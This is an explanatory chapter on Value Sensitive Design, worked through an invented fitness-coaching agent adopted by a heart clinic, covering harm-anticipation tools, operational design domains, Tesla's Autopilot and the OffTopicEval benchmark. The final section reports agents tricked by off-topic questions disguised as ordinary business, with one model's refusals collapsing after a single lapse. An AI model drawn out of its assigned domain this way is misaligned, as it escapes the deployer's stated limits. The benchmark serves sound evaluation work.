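Suppose the company in the invented case had used VSD from the beginning. In the conceptual investigation, the team lists office workers as direct stakeholders. Indirect stakeholders include colleagues who answer the telephones during walks and managers who must schedule meetings around the walks. The benefits are better health and a break from the desk. The harms include injury, loss of control over one's day, extra work for colleagues and exposure of personal data. These effects involve health, autonomy, fairness and privacy. The team defines health as the ability to do more without injury, which is a better definition than "more steps".

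For the empirical investigation, the company interviews some workers, then surveys 120 about four features:

| Feature | Strongly object | Find it appealing |
|---|---|---|
| Managers can see each worker's step count | 41 (34%) | 22 (18%) |
| The agent books walks without asking | 11 (9%) | 78 (65%) |
| The agent raises the target after a good week | 5 (4%) | 70 (58%) |
| The agent gives a reason for each new target | 1 (1%) | 66 (55%) |

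Any threshold between 7 and 10% removes the managers' access to step counts. At 7%, the company must also drop the automatic bookings, the most popular feature on the list, but at 10% it may keep them. In the survey, 11 of 120 people objected to the bookings, so the true share of objectors among all such workers could plausibly be anywhere from about 5 to 16%, which is too wide a range to settle the matter. The company chooses 10% and keeps the bookings.

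The rising target passes at every usual threshold, yet it is the feature that will later harm heart patients. No patients took part in the survey, so their objections could not count. Even if the five objectors were workers with weak hearts, the result would be the same, because it depends on how many people object strongly, not on how much each stands to lose. Following the advice to give priority to strongly affected stakeholders would protect them, but only if the company did so before counting votes.

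Using the value hierarchy, the team then writes three requirements and a test for each:

| Value | Norm | Design requirement | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health | The agent must not encourage unsafe exertion | The agent asks at the start, and monthly after that, whether a doctor has limited the user's exercise. If the answer is yes or missing, it sets no target until a clinician enters a limit, and it never exceeds that limit | In 1,000 simulated cases, no such user receives a target without a limit or above it |
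| Autonomy | People must be able to understand and refuse a new target | Each new target comes with its reason and a button that restores the old one | At least 18 of 20 new users can explain the change and reverse it within 30 seconds |
| Fairness | One person's walk must not leave colleagues with unplanned work | The agent books no walk that leaves a team's telephones unattended | In 1,000 simulated office days, no walk does so |

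The health requirement would have revealed the move to the clinic. When the first patient answered that a doctor had limited her exercise, the agent would have stopped. Someone at the clinic would then have had to ask her cardiologist for a limit, and would probably have started to wonder who the product was made for. Because the agent asks the question every month, it would also have detected the office worker who keeps wearing her wristband after a heart attack.

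Neither of the other requirements would have revealed anything. A patient who reads that her target has risen because she had a good week understands the reason, feels encouraged and leaves the new target in place. The agent meets the company's definition of respecting her autonomy, yet leads her to exceed her cardiologist's limit. The fairness requirement has no effect on a patient at home on sick leave, because she has no team whose telephones need answering.

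The health requirement works because it makes the agent check each user's health while it is in use, and users' health differs between the office and the clinic. If the company had translated the same value into "no participant suffers an injury during a six-week office trial", the agent would have passed once and the clinic would have learned nothing about the risk to its own patients. The health check can still miss people with heart disease, because a nurse who enrols fifty patients in an afternoon might answer "no" for all of them to get the agent started, and some people with the disease have not seen a doctor about it.

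The company might also never have written the requirement to ask workers about medical limits every month, because they have all declared themselves fit for exercise and the question seems a needless burden. The question is needed for a borderline stakeholder, the worker who signs the declaration truthfully and then falls ill. The three investigations do not guarantee that anyone will think of her. To find such cases, designers can also write value scenarios, which are short stories about a system in use over a long period.

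### How designers carry out VSD

Few published projects follow the whole method. Winkler and Spiekermann searched for VSD literature from 1996 to 2016 and were able to read 219 papers. Of these, 106 used none of the method's three investigations, and 63 only analysed values conceptually. Another 22 contributed to particular methods, and 11 proposed extensions of VSD. Only 17 developed a technology using all three investigations, and four of those reported returning to an earlier investigation.

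All but one of the 17 complete projects began with the conceptual investigation, but only three described a specific or reproducible way of identifying stakeholders. Eleven took their technical solutions from features of existing products and relied mostly on the researchers' own background knowledge. Seven recognised that values might conflict, but only one of them used a structured method to deal with this, called value dams and flows. Some teams may have taken steps they didn't report, but other designers cannot learn from those.

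A more recent review, Cociancig and Heuer's *Toward a Clearer Process for Value Sensitive Artificial Intelligence* (2026), covers 37 studies, published up to 2024, that applied VSD to AI systems without altering its principles. Thirty-four included a conceptual investigation and 21 completed all three investigations, but only one reported repeating any phase. Cociancig and Heuer left out papers that used no investigation at all, so the higher share of complete projects than in the earlier review does not show that practice has improved. Reported repetition is easier to compare, and it fell from four of 17 complete projects in the earlier review to one of 37 studies in this one, although the numbers are small and reporting may again be incomplete.

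Gerdes and Frandsen concluded in a 2023 review that VSD researchers neglect technical investigations. Cociancig and Heuer, who cite that review, did not find the same neglect in the AI studies, but the researchers wrote vaguely of "technical analyses" or "prototype developments" without explaining how they got from values to requirements. The studies also used much the same approach for every kind of AI, from recommender systems to missiles, and only one mentioned generative AI. The published record therefore contains very little about VSD for the language-model agents that people now use at work.

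The use of VSD is even less well documented in medicine. A review co-written by Walsh, of Vanderbilt University Medical Center, looked for practical uses of healthcare AI that included elements of VSD. Of the 819 articles found, nine qualified.

These reviews count the steps a team completed, but a team can complete every step and still build a poor product. The 2021 workshop report proposes harder tests, such as whether stakeholders find VSD products more acceptable than ordinarily designed ones, and whether VSD succeeds where ordinary design has failed. It also calls for a collection of failed projects, since design researchers usually publish their successes. Without such comparisons, the case for VSD rests mainly on the plausibility of its steps and on examples like the cookie project. For the coaching agent, a fair comparison would give two teams the same brief and deadline, have only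 one team use VSD, and measure which agent did less harm after a clinic adopted it.

### Whether VSD needs an ethical theory

VSD does not commit designers to any ethical theory. Noëmi Manders-Huits, one of its best-known critics, argues that it therefore risks the naturalistic fallacy, the mistake of concluding from how things are that they ought to be so. If an empirical investigation finds that 58% of workers like a rising target, it does not follow that the target ought to rise. The problem is worse when designers have a commercial interest in what people like. *Investigating Employees’ Concerns and Wishes Regarding Digital Stress Management Interventions*, which applied VSD to a product quite similar to the invented coaching agent, presents greater acceptance and use as a benefit of the method, although people may accept an agent that does them no good.

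Friedman and her colleague David Hendry reply that philosophers disagree about ethical theory, and that a neutral method can be adapted to many settings. Designers may add a theory that suits their project, as Aimee van Wynsberghe did when she based the design of healthcare robots on care ethics, which stresses relationships and people's needs. The conceptual investigation also lets designers argue about what ought to be, instead of taking the answer from a survey. These are good reasons not to impose one theory on everyone, but designers seldom choose one themselves. Only two of the 37 AI studies that Cociancig and Heuer reviewed took their values from an explicit ethical theory.

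Bednar and Spiekermann tested whether ethical theories affect which values people identify. *Eliciting Values for Technology Design with Moral Philosophy* (2022) reports that each theory contributed differently. Bednar gives more detail in her dissertation. Utilitarianism, which judges actions by their consequences for everyone's well-being, inspired many ideas about many kinds of value. Virtue ethics added traits of good character. Deontology, which judges actions by duties, confirmed important values that had already come up and drew attention to social ones. Together, the theories added considerably to the values in the technology roadmap that participants had drawn up beforehand.

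Because the ethical questions followed the roadmap, some of the additional values may have come from thinking about the product for longer. Even with the theories, participants mostly named mainstream values and those that concern individuals, and neglected social and environmental issues. Bednar and Spiekermann conclude that designers should use several theories, which seems sensible for the coaching agent too. A team that thinks only about total benefit may accept a rising target because it helps most people. A duty not to injure anyone would lead the team to ask about the few it might harm, but with either approach the team has to know that those people exist.

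Designers who use several theories still have to decide what to do when the theories disagree. Van de Wal, Dirksen and colleagues (2026) see a related difficulty in government, where officials who decide whether to deploy a system must justify a binding decision in advance to people with conflicting values. The researchers argue on conceptual grounds that VSD has a limited ability to provide that justification. The clinic's director faces a similar difficulty, because the hierarchy can show which value a requirement serves but not whether faster recovery for most patients justifies a higher risk for one.

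### Lists of values and what they leave out

Friedman and Peter Kahn published a list of values that technology often affects, which now has 13 entries. Some are familiar, such as privacy, autonomy, trust and human welfare. Others are less obvious, such as calmness, courtesy (a later addition) and universal usability, the aim that everyone should be able to use a product. Such a list saves time and gives an engineer in a sceptical company some authority for raising the subject of values. Le Dantec, Poole and Wyche objected in 2009 that the list elevates its values above others that may matter just as much in a particular place. They wanted designers to discover values in people's own experience.

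Friedman and colleagues accept much of this. They call such lists incomplete at best and warn that designers can misuse them to favour some values over others of equal importance. They never meant their list to be final, and other researchers have proposed additions, such as "freedom", which Burmeister, Weckert and Williamson suggested after studying older people in Australia. Borning and Muller recommended in 2012 that anyone who publishes a list should explain the context it came from. They also argued that a universal list raises the question of who has the authority to write it, but that if every group has only its own values, designers have little basis for comparing or criticising them.

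The AI studies partly support the objection. For most of the listed values, researchers drew on literature or their own views more often than on stakeholders, although autonomy and trust came from both sources about equally. Autonomy appeared in 17 of the 37 studies and privacy in 15, while universal usability appeared in none. However, the studies also considered many values outside the list, such as reliability and transparency, so the list restricted researchers less than its critics feared.

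For the coaching agent, the company could pick autonomy and welfare from the list without interviewing anyone. It would be less likely to learn that a woman in rehabilitation wants to trust her own body again, which she might say in an interview. An agent that served this value might praise her for stopping when she felt tired, whereas the company's agent treats stopping as a missed target. A good approach is to interview people before showing them any list, and then use the list to check for omissions.

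### Who gets a say

Open-ended interviews help only the people whom designers choose to interview. Researchers also decide the order in which to hear stakeholders and what counts as a finding. The 2021 workshop report acknowledges that VSD researchers had not dealt directly with power, and that many projects assumed existing policies and laws would lead people to do the right thing. Low-level employees may have little control over a system and may not feel safe criticising it. Friedman and colleagues therefore advise designers to make participation as safe as possible and to use advocates for people who cannot speak for themselves. They also suggest stating a project's values openly at the start, which gives less powerful stakeholders something to appeal to.

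This is useful advice, but it assumes designers are free to follow it. Donia and Shaw (2021), in *Ethics and Values in Design*, reviewed 18 approaches to bringing ethics or values into design, including VSD. None treated culture and other large social forces as the main influence on a designer's work, and only one of the 13 critiques they examined did. Donia and Shaw argue that the field overestimates how freely designers can act, especially in companies, and so neglects the institutions that limit them.

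The coaching company's designers might do everything VSD recommends and still face this obstacle. Their monthly health question annoys thousands of fit office workers, whose employers pay for the product. It also stops the agent for every heart patient, and would make it harder to sell fifty licences to a clinic. The patients it protects are not customers yet and are not represented at the meeting where a sales manager proposes to remove it.

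## Anticipating unplanned uses before release

The monthly health question in the invented case protects heart patients only if someone at the company considers ill users when writing the requirements. Albrechtslund (2007), in *Ethics and technology design*, doubts that VSD prepares designers to do this. He argues that VSD can account for human values as comprehensively as its researchers promise only if people use a product roughly as its designers intended, and that VSD leaves this assumption unexamined. He calls this the "positivist problem". One of his counterexamples is the telephone, which he says was originally an aid for people with impaired hearing.

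Albrechtslund takes his alternative from Don Ihde, a philosopher of technology, who holds that a technology has no basic meaning apart from the contexts in which people use it. Ihde calls this multistability. A line drawing of a cube can look like a cube from two different angles or, with some imagination, like an ant-like animal, and none of these readings is the true one. Tools are similarly open to different uses. VSD researchers had written that a screwdriver is good for tightening screws but makes a poor ladle or pillow. Albrechtslund answers that it also makes a tent peg or a weapon, and that artists have scratched paintings with it.

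### The augmented window

Albrechtslund's main example comes from the VSD lab itself. Researchers there replaced an office window with a large video screen showing live pictures from a camera outside the building. They hoped to give people in windowless offices some of the benefits of a view of nature. Albrechtslund reports that the screen was better than a blank wall but not as good as a real window. But the camera and screen also work as surveillance equipment, because someone could store, enlarge and share the pictures, which a window doesn't allow. He suggests that designers could reduce the problem by leaving out storage and zoom.

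The VSD researchers had noticed the problem too. People in the offices told them they worried about the privacy of those outside, so the researchers also studied the passers-by, as indirect stakeholders, in a project called "The Watcher and the Watched". Both groups had concerns about privacy. Albrechtslund acknowledges this work, but it weakens his example, because the researchers discovered the second use by following VSD and asking people. However, they already had a working screen to ask about, so the case is better evidence that VSD can reveal an unplanned use during a trial than that a team can foresee one before anything is built.

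Albrechtslund also attributes a stronger assumption to VSD than its researchers made. The workshop on user autonomy in the 1990s had already recommended adjustable systems because no designer knows the users perfectly. His argument about completeness is sounder. If a product's possible uses are inexhaustible, no team can list them all, and no design method can certify the product as safe from future ethical problems. People who believe a method can do this may check the product less carefully. He accepts that designers can foresee some uses and wants them to imagine as many as they can, provided they treat the result as anticipation, not prediction.

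Designers can guard against many uses they haven't listed, because different uses often share a danger. The coaching company could not name every organisation that might hand out its wristbands, from maternity wards to prisons, but it could ask how future wearers might differ from healthy office staff. For example, a doctor may have limited their exercise, or they may be unable to refuse the wristband. An agent that checks for medical limits before setting a target protects patients on a maternity ward as well as at the heart clinic, even if nobody at the company thought of either.

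### Value scenarios

Designers have long written scenarios about a single feature and the immediate setting of its use. Value scenarios, as Friedman and colleagues describe them, also cover indirect stakeholders, the values at stake, and what happens when many people use a system for a long time. Designers can write these scenarios themselves, as one team did before a study of phone apps that let parents monitor teenagers. Stakeholders can write them too, and in another project homeless young people wrote about mobile phones and safety.

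A value scenario for the invented coaching agent might read:

> Ruth, who is 61, gets a wristband from the clinic three weeks after her heart attack. Her calendar is empty because she is on sick leave, so the agent books nine walks on her first day. By the second week she has beaten every target. Her physiotherapist now starts each Monday with a list of patients ranked by steps, and gives Ruth's supervised exercise session to a man who has hardly walked. Ruth would like to pause the agent, but patients who pause it get a phone call and she doesn't want to seem lazy. Her daughter starts joining her evening walks because she dislikes how her mother looks after them. Two years later, the hospital group that owns the clinic has 4,000 patients on the agent and half as many physiotherapists as before.

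The company had assumed, without realizing it, that meetings would limit the number of walks. They did in the office, so nobody needed to set a maximum, but an empty calendar has no such limit. A daily cap on bookings would fix this and would take very little work to add before release.

The pause button still works as it did in the office, but patients hesitate to press it once the clinic treats a pause as a lapse. The company could let patients pause without telling the clinic, although a physiotherapist might reasonably want to know when someone has stopped walking because of pain. The team would have to discuss that conflict with patients and physiotherapists.

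The ranking does the most harm, because the patient who overexerts herself seems to need the least help. The company could show steps only in relation to the limit set by each patient's cardiologist, which would put Ruth at the top of a list of concerns. No feature would stop the hospital group from cutting staff, so the company can only attach conditions to the sale or refuse it.

The story is a guess, and the company should ask physiotherapists whether clinics would behave like this. It also begins with the clinic already using the agent. Writing a scenario helps a team work out the consequences of a use, but somebody has to suggest the use first.

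### Cards, misuse cases and stakeholder sessions

The Envisioning Cards, a set of 32 that VSD researchers published in 2011, can help with that first suggestion. Each card has a title and a picture on one side and a theme with a short design activity on the other. A team picks a card, does the activity for its own product and notes what it would change. The cards cover four criteria: stakeholders, time, values and pervasiveness. The titles below are real, but the questions and answers are invented for the coaching agent.

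| Criterion | Card | A question for the company | A possible answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stakeholders | Changing Hands | Who might wear the wristband after its first owner? | A worker gives hers to her father, who has angina |
| Time | Reappropriation | What else might people use the agent for in five years? | A clinic uses it for rehabilitation |
| Values | Perceptions of a Value | Does "health" mean the same to every wearer? | To someone who has been ill, it may mean living without fear |
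| Pervasiveness | Political Realities | Who could demand the data if everyone wore one? | An insurer makes step counts a condition of sick pay |

The "Reappropriation" card addresses part of Albrechtslund's criticism by making unplanned use an ordinary topic for a design meeting. Friedman and colleagues list several projects that used the cards, including a professional workshop on software that profiles people to persuade them. The list shows that the cards are practical, but not that teams who use them foresee more of what later happens.

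Misuse cases come from security engineering. An ordinary use case lists the actions a user takes to reach a goal. To write a misuse case, the team imagines someone who wants to do harm with the system, lists that person's actions, and adds a feature or rule that would block one of them. For the coaching agent, the person might be a manager who wants to get rid of staff in poor health. The manager offers everyone a wristband, watches for a sudden drop in someone's step count, and finds a pretext to dismiss them. The company can block the second action by keeping individual step counts from managers.

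A team that looked only for malicious uses would miss the clinic, because the nurse who buys the licences means well. In the EU's AI Act, "reasonably foreseeable misuse" does not require ill will. A team can use this broader definition and write cases about people who are hurried, hopeful or badly informed.

Designers can hold sessions with indirect stakeholders, who may know about situations the designers have never encountered. In the study of phone apps for monitoring teenagers, participants first played a parent who uses the app, then the parent of a child whose friend's parent uses it. Switching roles makes one person consider both sides. In a project on phones and safety, homeless young people, service providers and police officers worked on designs, then reconsidered them after receiving a prompt such as a scenario or an Envisioning Card.

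The coaching company could run a similar session with office workers, first as wearers and then as relatives of a wearer. Someone whose husband has had a heart attack might well ask what the agent would do to him. But the company would need luck to have such a person in the session, and would do better to invite an occupational health nurse, who has seen people return to work after an illness.

### Language models that suggest harms

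Workshops take time, and the people in them may all overlook the same thing. Since 2023, researchers have therefore built tools in which language models add suggestions. One is *AHA!* (Buçinca, Pham and colleagues, 2023), short for "Anticipating Harms of AI". The user briefly describes a planned system and the ways it might fail, and GPT-3 proposes direct and indirect stakeholders. The program then makes a table with a row for each stakeholder and a column for each kind of failure, and writes an unfinished story for every cell. For a hiring system, for example, the reader imagines being a suitable applicant whom the system has wrongly rejected, and completes a sentence about how this might harm them. Both GPT-3 and paid online workers write endings, which the design team reviews.

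Buçinca and colleagues tried this on five systems, including software for hiring, lending and diagnosing disease. They collected 4,113 endings from GPT-3 and 98 workers, and judged only 7% of them meaningless or not harms. For the hiring system, the workers' endings covered an average of 11.1 kinds of harm per stakeholder, GPT-3's covered 10.9, and the combined set covered 13.6. The combined set had twice as many endings, which probably explains some of the gain, and the researchers did not compare it with an equally large set from one source. Nine professionals who reviewed the results found harms they believed they would have missed. They disagreed about whether teams should use the tool at the start or only to check their own ideas, and pointed out that somebody has to read all the output.

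In the pilot tests, when a story left open how people would use the system's output, the workers and GPT-3 tended to invent problematic uses instead of describing harms. Buçinca and colleagues corrected this by stating the use in the story. That was sensible for their purpose, but it removed the suggestions of problematic uses that the coaching company needs. If the company described its office product, it would mostly receive descriptions of harms to office workers and the people around them.

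*When and How AI Should Assist Brainstorming for AI Impact Assessment* (2026) describes a more recent tool that also starts from a stated use. The software works inside an online whiteboard, where it takes the use a group is discussing and adds one risk in fewer than ten words. Its instructions require the model to give a specific risk, such as misjudging CVs with non-English names, rather than a vague one, such as "creates bias in the system".

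### Language models that suggest uses

*Farsight* (Wang, Kulkarni and colleagues, 2024) presents a tool of the same name that suggests possible uses of an application as well as harms. It is for people who build an application by writing a prompt, the instructions that tell a language model what to do. The tool compares the prompt with more than 3,000 news reports of AI failures and displays a warning symbol if some are similar. A sidebar lists these reports and a few possible uses, each with a harm. The user can then open a diagram that branches from the application to its uses, from each use to its stakeholders and from each stakeholder to harms. The user can edit or add to any branch.

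Farsight sorts uses into intended ones, misuse by malicious people, and high-stakes uses in fields such as medicine, finance and law. The clinic's use would count as high-stakes, so Farsight covers well-meaning adopters, whom a search for malicious users would miss. When study participants worked on software for detecting toxic language, Farsight sometimes suggested that personnel departments might use it to screen job applicants. Most participants had not expected this, and it led some to ask what would happen to applicants whom the software misjudged.

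The study involved 42 people at Google. Each listed harms for an email summariser unaided, then used one of three aids on the toxicity software, and finally listed harms for an article summariser unaided. Those who used Farsight named 2.4 more harms at the end than at the beginning, and those who used a simpler version without the diagram named 3 more. Those who used a written guide did not improve. Farsight users also more often started by considering who would use the product, whereas most had previously started with its technical faults.

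The number of harms rose, but seven raters, four of whom co-wrote the paper, found no significant change in how likely or severe the harms were. The raters barely agreed with one another (their average kappa was 0.14 for likelihood and 0.09 for severity, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement), so they could easily have missed a real difference. None of them took part as an expert in the products' fields or as someone the products might affect. The final task came in the same session, so it is unclear how long the new habit lasts.

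A tool also has to reach people who would not look for it. In an earlier Farsight study, none of the six participants without expertise in responsible AI had usually thought about harms when writing prompts. *I Don't Think RAI Applies to My Model* (2025) tries to interest such developers with memorable "sticky stories".

Herdel, Šćepanović and colleagues (2024) search for uses more systematically in *ExploreGen*. Their program gives GPT-4 the name of a technology, which was facial recognition in their test, and asks for uses in 46 listed domains, such as education and social media. Without the list, GPT-4 would mostly repeat the best-known uses. For each use, GPT-4 states the domain, the purpose, the capability involved, who runs the system and who is subject to it. It then discards uses it considers unrealistic and sorts the rest by their risk level under the EU's AI Act. The program also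 checks three million research papers to find which of the uses nobody has discussed in them. In this test, those included identifying illegal loggers.

The domain list would be the most useful part for the coaching company. A model prompted for a healthcare use of the agent would very probably list rehabilitation. The separate entries for who runs the system and who is subject to it would also show that a clinic and a patient had replaced the employer and worker.

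In nine small studies with 25 practitioners, participants found the suggestions realistic, and compliance experts agreed with 94.5% of the risk levels. The list also covered 96% of the uses that Herdel and colleagues had found in the research literature, but GPT-4 had probably learned from much of that literature, so the 96% may partly reflect what it remembered. Developers who read about the uses without seeing the legal risk levels evidently worried little about them. They rated most as only slightly risky to society, although more than half were high-risk or prohibited under the Act.

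### Matching a product to past incidents

Tang, Zhang and Huang (2026), in *RiskLens*, start from failures that have already happened. The user describes a product, and GPT-4o assigns it a value on eight features, including its field, its users and its type of output. The program scores 2,034 recorded incidents for relevance:

relevance = σ(β₁m₁ + … + β₈m₈ + β × text similarity + b)

Each m is 1 if the product and the incident share a given feature and 0 otherwise. The βs are learned weights, b is a learned constant, and σ converts the total into a score between 0 and 1. A language model then uses the five highest-scoring incidents to write explanations, scenarios for the new product and possible precautions.

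Suppose every feature has a weight of 0.5, the text has a weight of 2 and b is −3. Suppose also that the incidents include the chatbot Tessa's dieting advice. If the coaching company describes an office product, the description shares two features with Tessa and has a text similarity of 0.4, so the total is −1.2 and the score is 0.23. If the company describes a product for patients, with five shared features and a similarity of 0.7, the total is 0.9 and the score is 0.71. The company would probably see the Tessa case only if it had already thought of patients. It should therefore enter a separate description for each field the agent might plausibly move into.

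In the main test, a language model rated the incidents RiskLens chose above those from a generic search in 86.2% of comparisons, and in 85.3% for products from the following twenty months. Tang and colleagues also had 21 people use the tool and added 13 features based on their comments, such as which vulnerable groups a product affects and what safeguards it already has. These raised the figure to 91.4%. But GPT-4o had also supplied the relevance scores used to train the program, so the percentages mainly measure agreement between language models about relevance, although the researchers checked a sample against human judgement. The test on later products shows whether the matching still works on new descriptions, not whether those products went on to cause similar incidents.

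### When designers accept suggestions too soon

A fluent list of uses may also persuade a team that it has thought enough. In *How Designers Envision Value-Oriented AI Design Concepts with Generative AI*, Sinlapanuntakul, Dangol and colleagues (2026) observed 18 designers who each chose one value from a list of ten and spent 20 minutes designing an AI product around it with tools such as ChatGPT. They then interviewed the designers. Thirteen had accepted the AI's ideas too early, largely because the ideas sounded technically expert and seemed to fit the chosen value. One designer later realised that several rounds of plausible answers had given them a false sense of having explored the possibilities.

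Sixteen designers had trouble making their value concrete. They were better at noticing that an idea felt wrong than at describing a good one, which suggests that harms are an easier starting point for a workshop than ideals. Even so, they left some conflicts out of their sketches. They gave users no visible way to overrule a product meant to support autonomy, and they did not account for the computing power needed by a product meant to promote sustainability.

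The study had no group working without AI, so it cannot show how much of this the tools caused. People also settle early on their own ideas, and 20 minutes is a short time. Sinlapanuntakul and colleagues stress that the exercise was not a VSD process, because it covered only one value and did not investigate stakeholders. Designers who paused before accepting a suggestion noted more constraints and possible problems in their sketches. It therefore seems wise for the coaching company to have each team member write down possible uses before anyone consults a model, and to ask a nurse to review the combined list.

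### What would count as success

*Assessing AI Impact Assessments* (2023) observed that the existing forms for assessing an AI system's impact had received little empirical evaluation. Researchers have since done more, but they have mostly evaluated the suggestions that models generate. *Evaluating the Capabilities of LLMs for Supporting Anticipatory Impact Assessment* (2024), for example, examines the quality of the generated impacts and the categories they cover. The studies of AHA!, Farsight, ExploreGen and RiskLens count harms, compare their variety, check them against the literature or ask a judge which look relevant. None of these measures compares a team's predictions with what people did after release.

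Two papers come closer. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026) uses the same labels for the AI risks that companies disclose and for 1,901 incidents, so readers can compare what companies warn about with what has gone wrong. But this compares whole companies, and a company may disclose a risk without having predicted any particular use. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) concerns forecasts of a model's safety, which researchers can check once the model is in use. But a simulation built from familiar requests would include few of the uses that nobody has tried yet.

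A direct test would require a company to date and store its list of predicted uses before release, then compare it with usage records and complaints. Suppose the coaching company lists 40 unplanned uses, and after two years it finds that ten unplanned uses have occurred, three of them harmful. Its list included six of the ten but only one of the three harmful uses, which matter most, and the other 34 predictions did not come true. A longer list might have included more of the ten, but it would have taken longer to read and produced more false alarms.

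Even this comparison can make a successful prediction look like a false alarm. If the company predicts that a clinic will adopt the agent and adds the health question in time, no patient is harmed and there is no incident to count. Usage records would still show that the clinic had adopted the agent, so researchers should compare uses as well as harms. They could also test a method on past cases, for example by giving a team the 2022 description of Tessa and asking what might go wrong. A language model may have been trained on news reports about Tessa, so a fair test of an AI tool needs incidents from after its training.

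A correct prediction helps only if it also changes what people do. Tessa's designers predicted that women who were already ill might try to join their trial, but their precaution relied on a helpline that the charity later decided to close.

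## Stating and enforcing the limits of intended use

A company that has predicted a harmful use of its agent needs some way to prevent it. It can state in a manual or contract who the product is for, build in a check that detects when the agent has left its domain, or withhold the permissions that the harmful use would require. The invented coaching company could print "for healthy office staff only" on the box, have the agent look for signs that a wearer is ill, or make it unable to set a target above a doctor's limit. The words on the box protect patients only if somebody at the clinic reads them. The check doesn't depend on anyone reading the box, but it will sometimes be wrong. The restriction on targets holds even when the agent makes a mistake, provided someone has entered the right limit.

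### The operational design domain

Engineers of automated vehicles have a well-developed way of stating such limits, the operational design domain (ODD), which lists the conditions an automated system is designed for. For a car, these might be motorways, daylight, dry weather and speeds below 100 km/h. Other people, and sometimes the car's own software, can check an ODD, whereas an intended domain may exist only in its designers' heads. An ODD for the coaching agent might read: "Adults under 65 with no medical limit on exercise, on working days, with a calendar that shows their meetings."

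An operational design domain (ODD) defines where a system can operate safely, but the system may still have several safe options that serve different values. *Designing Value-Aligned Traffic Agents through Conflict Sensitivity* (Rakow, Collenette and colleagues, 2025) therefore proposes a value-aligned ODD (VODD). It also sets out which goals a vehicle may trade off without asking and when it must pass the decision to someone else. Each VODD lists the conditions for entering, staying in and leaving the domain, and how confident the vehicle must be that they are met.

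In one of their examples, a car on a motorway may choose for itself among reducing emissions, saving time and helping traffic flow smoothly. None of these goals ranks above the others. The car may enter this domain only if it does not plan to leave the motorway within 60 seconds. The driver has accepted a journey up to 20% longer, and if the car is 85% confident that it will exceed this tolerance, it asks the driver what to do. On a 100-minute journey, the car could decide by itself to spend ten extra minutes behind a slow lorry to save fuel, but it would have to ask about a 25-minute delay. If it is 70% confident that it must leave the motorway within 30 seconds, it hands over control.

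A VODD for the coaching agent might let it choose between more steps and fewer interruptions while its wearer is healthy, and hand the choice to a clinician when a medical limit appears. Rakow and colleagues' proposal is untested and leaves open what counts as upholding a value. It also depends on the agent detecting when a condition no longer holds. A car can usually determine its location, but the coaching agent reads only step counts and calendars, so it cannot detect a heart attack.

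### Tesla's Autopilot

Tesla stated where drivers should use its Autopilot system but for years did little to enforce this. Autopilot steered the car within its lane and kept its distance from the car ahead, while the driver had to watch the road and be ready to take over. Tesla's manual described the steering function as suitable for highways with controlled access, which have no crossings, but the software let drivers switch it on elsewhere. In Florida, in 2016 and again in 2019, a Tesla on Autopilot drove into a lorry crossing the road, and the Tesla's driver died. After the first crash, the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents but cannot order changes, recommended that carmakers restrict such systems to the conditions they were designed for. Tesla argued that these limits did not apply to a driver-assistance system, because the driver decides where to use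 it.

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which has the power to demand recalls, investigated Tesla's Autopilot from 2021 to April 2024 and reviewed 956 crashes. It found that foreseeable misuse by drivers had apparently played a part in at least 13 fatal crashes. Its investigators concluded that Autopilot checked drivers' attention too weakly given how much it allowed them to do, and that drivers expected more of it than it could deliver. Tesla had already recalled about two million cars in December 2023 and updated their software with stronger warnings and extra checks. NHTSA then opened another inquiry into whether these changes were enough, partly because crashes had continued and drivers could reverse some of the changes.

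In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami found Tesla one-third responsible for a fatal crash in 2019 and ordered it to pay about $243 million. The driver had been using Autopilot on an ordinary road and had bent down to look for a dropped phone. In December 2025 California's Department of Motor Vehicles adopted a judge's finding that the name "Autopilot" misled buyers. Early in 2026 Tesla stopped offering Autopilot on new cars in the United States and dropped the name from its marketing in California.

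The crash reviews cannot show how many deaths a strict limit on roads would have prevented, since inattentive drivers also crash on motorways. But the cars had maps and could identify the road they were on, so Tesla could have enforced that limit much more easily than the requirement that drivers pay attention. It left both largely to the driver. The coaching company would likewise be leaving its limits largely to its users if it relied on the words on the box.

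### Declining tasks outside an assigned purpose

The deployer of a language-model agent usually states the agent's domain in a system prompt, a set of instructions that the model receives before the user's first message. *OffTopicEval* (Lei, Gumma and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models keep to that domain. It used prompts for 21 agents, including a bank's helper and a medical scheduler, that listed what each should do and refuse. Each agent received 50 questions within its domain and 3,351 factual exam questions on unrelated subjects. A language model also rewrote the exam questions to look like the agent's ordinary business, so a maths problem might reach the medical scheduler as a question about appointment times.

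The score combines A, the percentage of proper questions the agent accepts, with R, the average of its refusal rates for plain and disguised off-topic questions:

score = 2 × A × R / (A + R)

An agent that accepts everything scores zero, as does one that refuses everything. GPT-5 accepted 99.1% of proper questions and refused an average of 80.9% of the others, for a score of 89. These are some of the results in English:

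| Model | Proper questions accepted (%) | Plain off-topic questions refused (%) | Disguised ones refused (%) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 99.8 | 95.1 | 95.2 | 97.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 94.8 | 99.9 | 99.2 | 97.1 |
| GPT-5 | 99.1 | 98.4 | 63.4 | 89.0 |
| Mistral (24B) | 73.1 | 99.9 | 76.4 | 80.0 |
| Llama-3.3 (70B) | 99.6 | 69.7 | 4.2 | 53.9 |

Newer models have since replaced the leaders in this table, and the best were already nearly perfect on this test in 2025. Smaller and cheaper models, which many products use, did much worse. One lapse could also lead to more. After Llama-3.3, acting as an HR assistant, accepted one disguised question, its refusal rate for further disguised questions fell from 69% to 3%.

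Lei and colleagues improved some models by following each user message with a sentence telling the model to return to its system prompt. Llama-3.3 then refused 85% of disguised questions and still accepted 98% of proper ones. But the same sentence cut Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite's acceptance rate for proper questions from 97% to 57%. A deployer who adds a stricter instruction therefore has to test the agent on ordinary work too.

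Deployers can also put a separate filter around the model. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation to Support Railways Engineering Tasks* (2026) describes an assistant that represents the meaning of each query, and of the passages it finds in its railway documents, as lists of numbers. It rejects the query if the average similarity between the query and the passages is below 0.3. Such filters can look more accurate than they are. *Fence* (2026) tested four filters on 154 proper and 46 off-topic queries, and they classified between 72 and 77% correctly. Accepting every query would also have achieved 77%. On macro F1, which gives both classes equal weight and has a maximum of 1, a small model trained for the job scored 0.66, and the other three filters scored 0.44 to 0.54.

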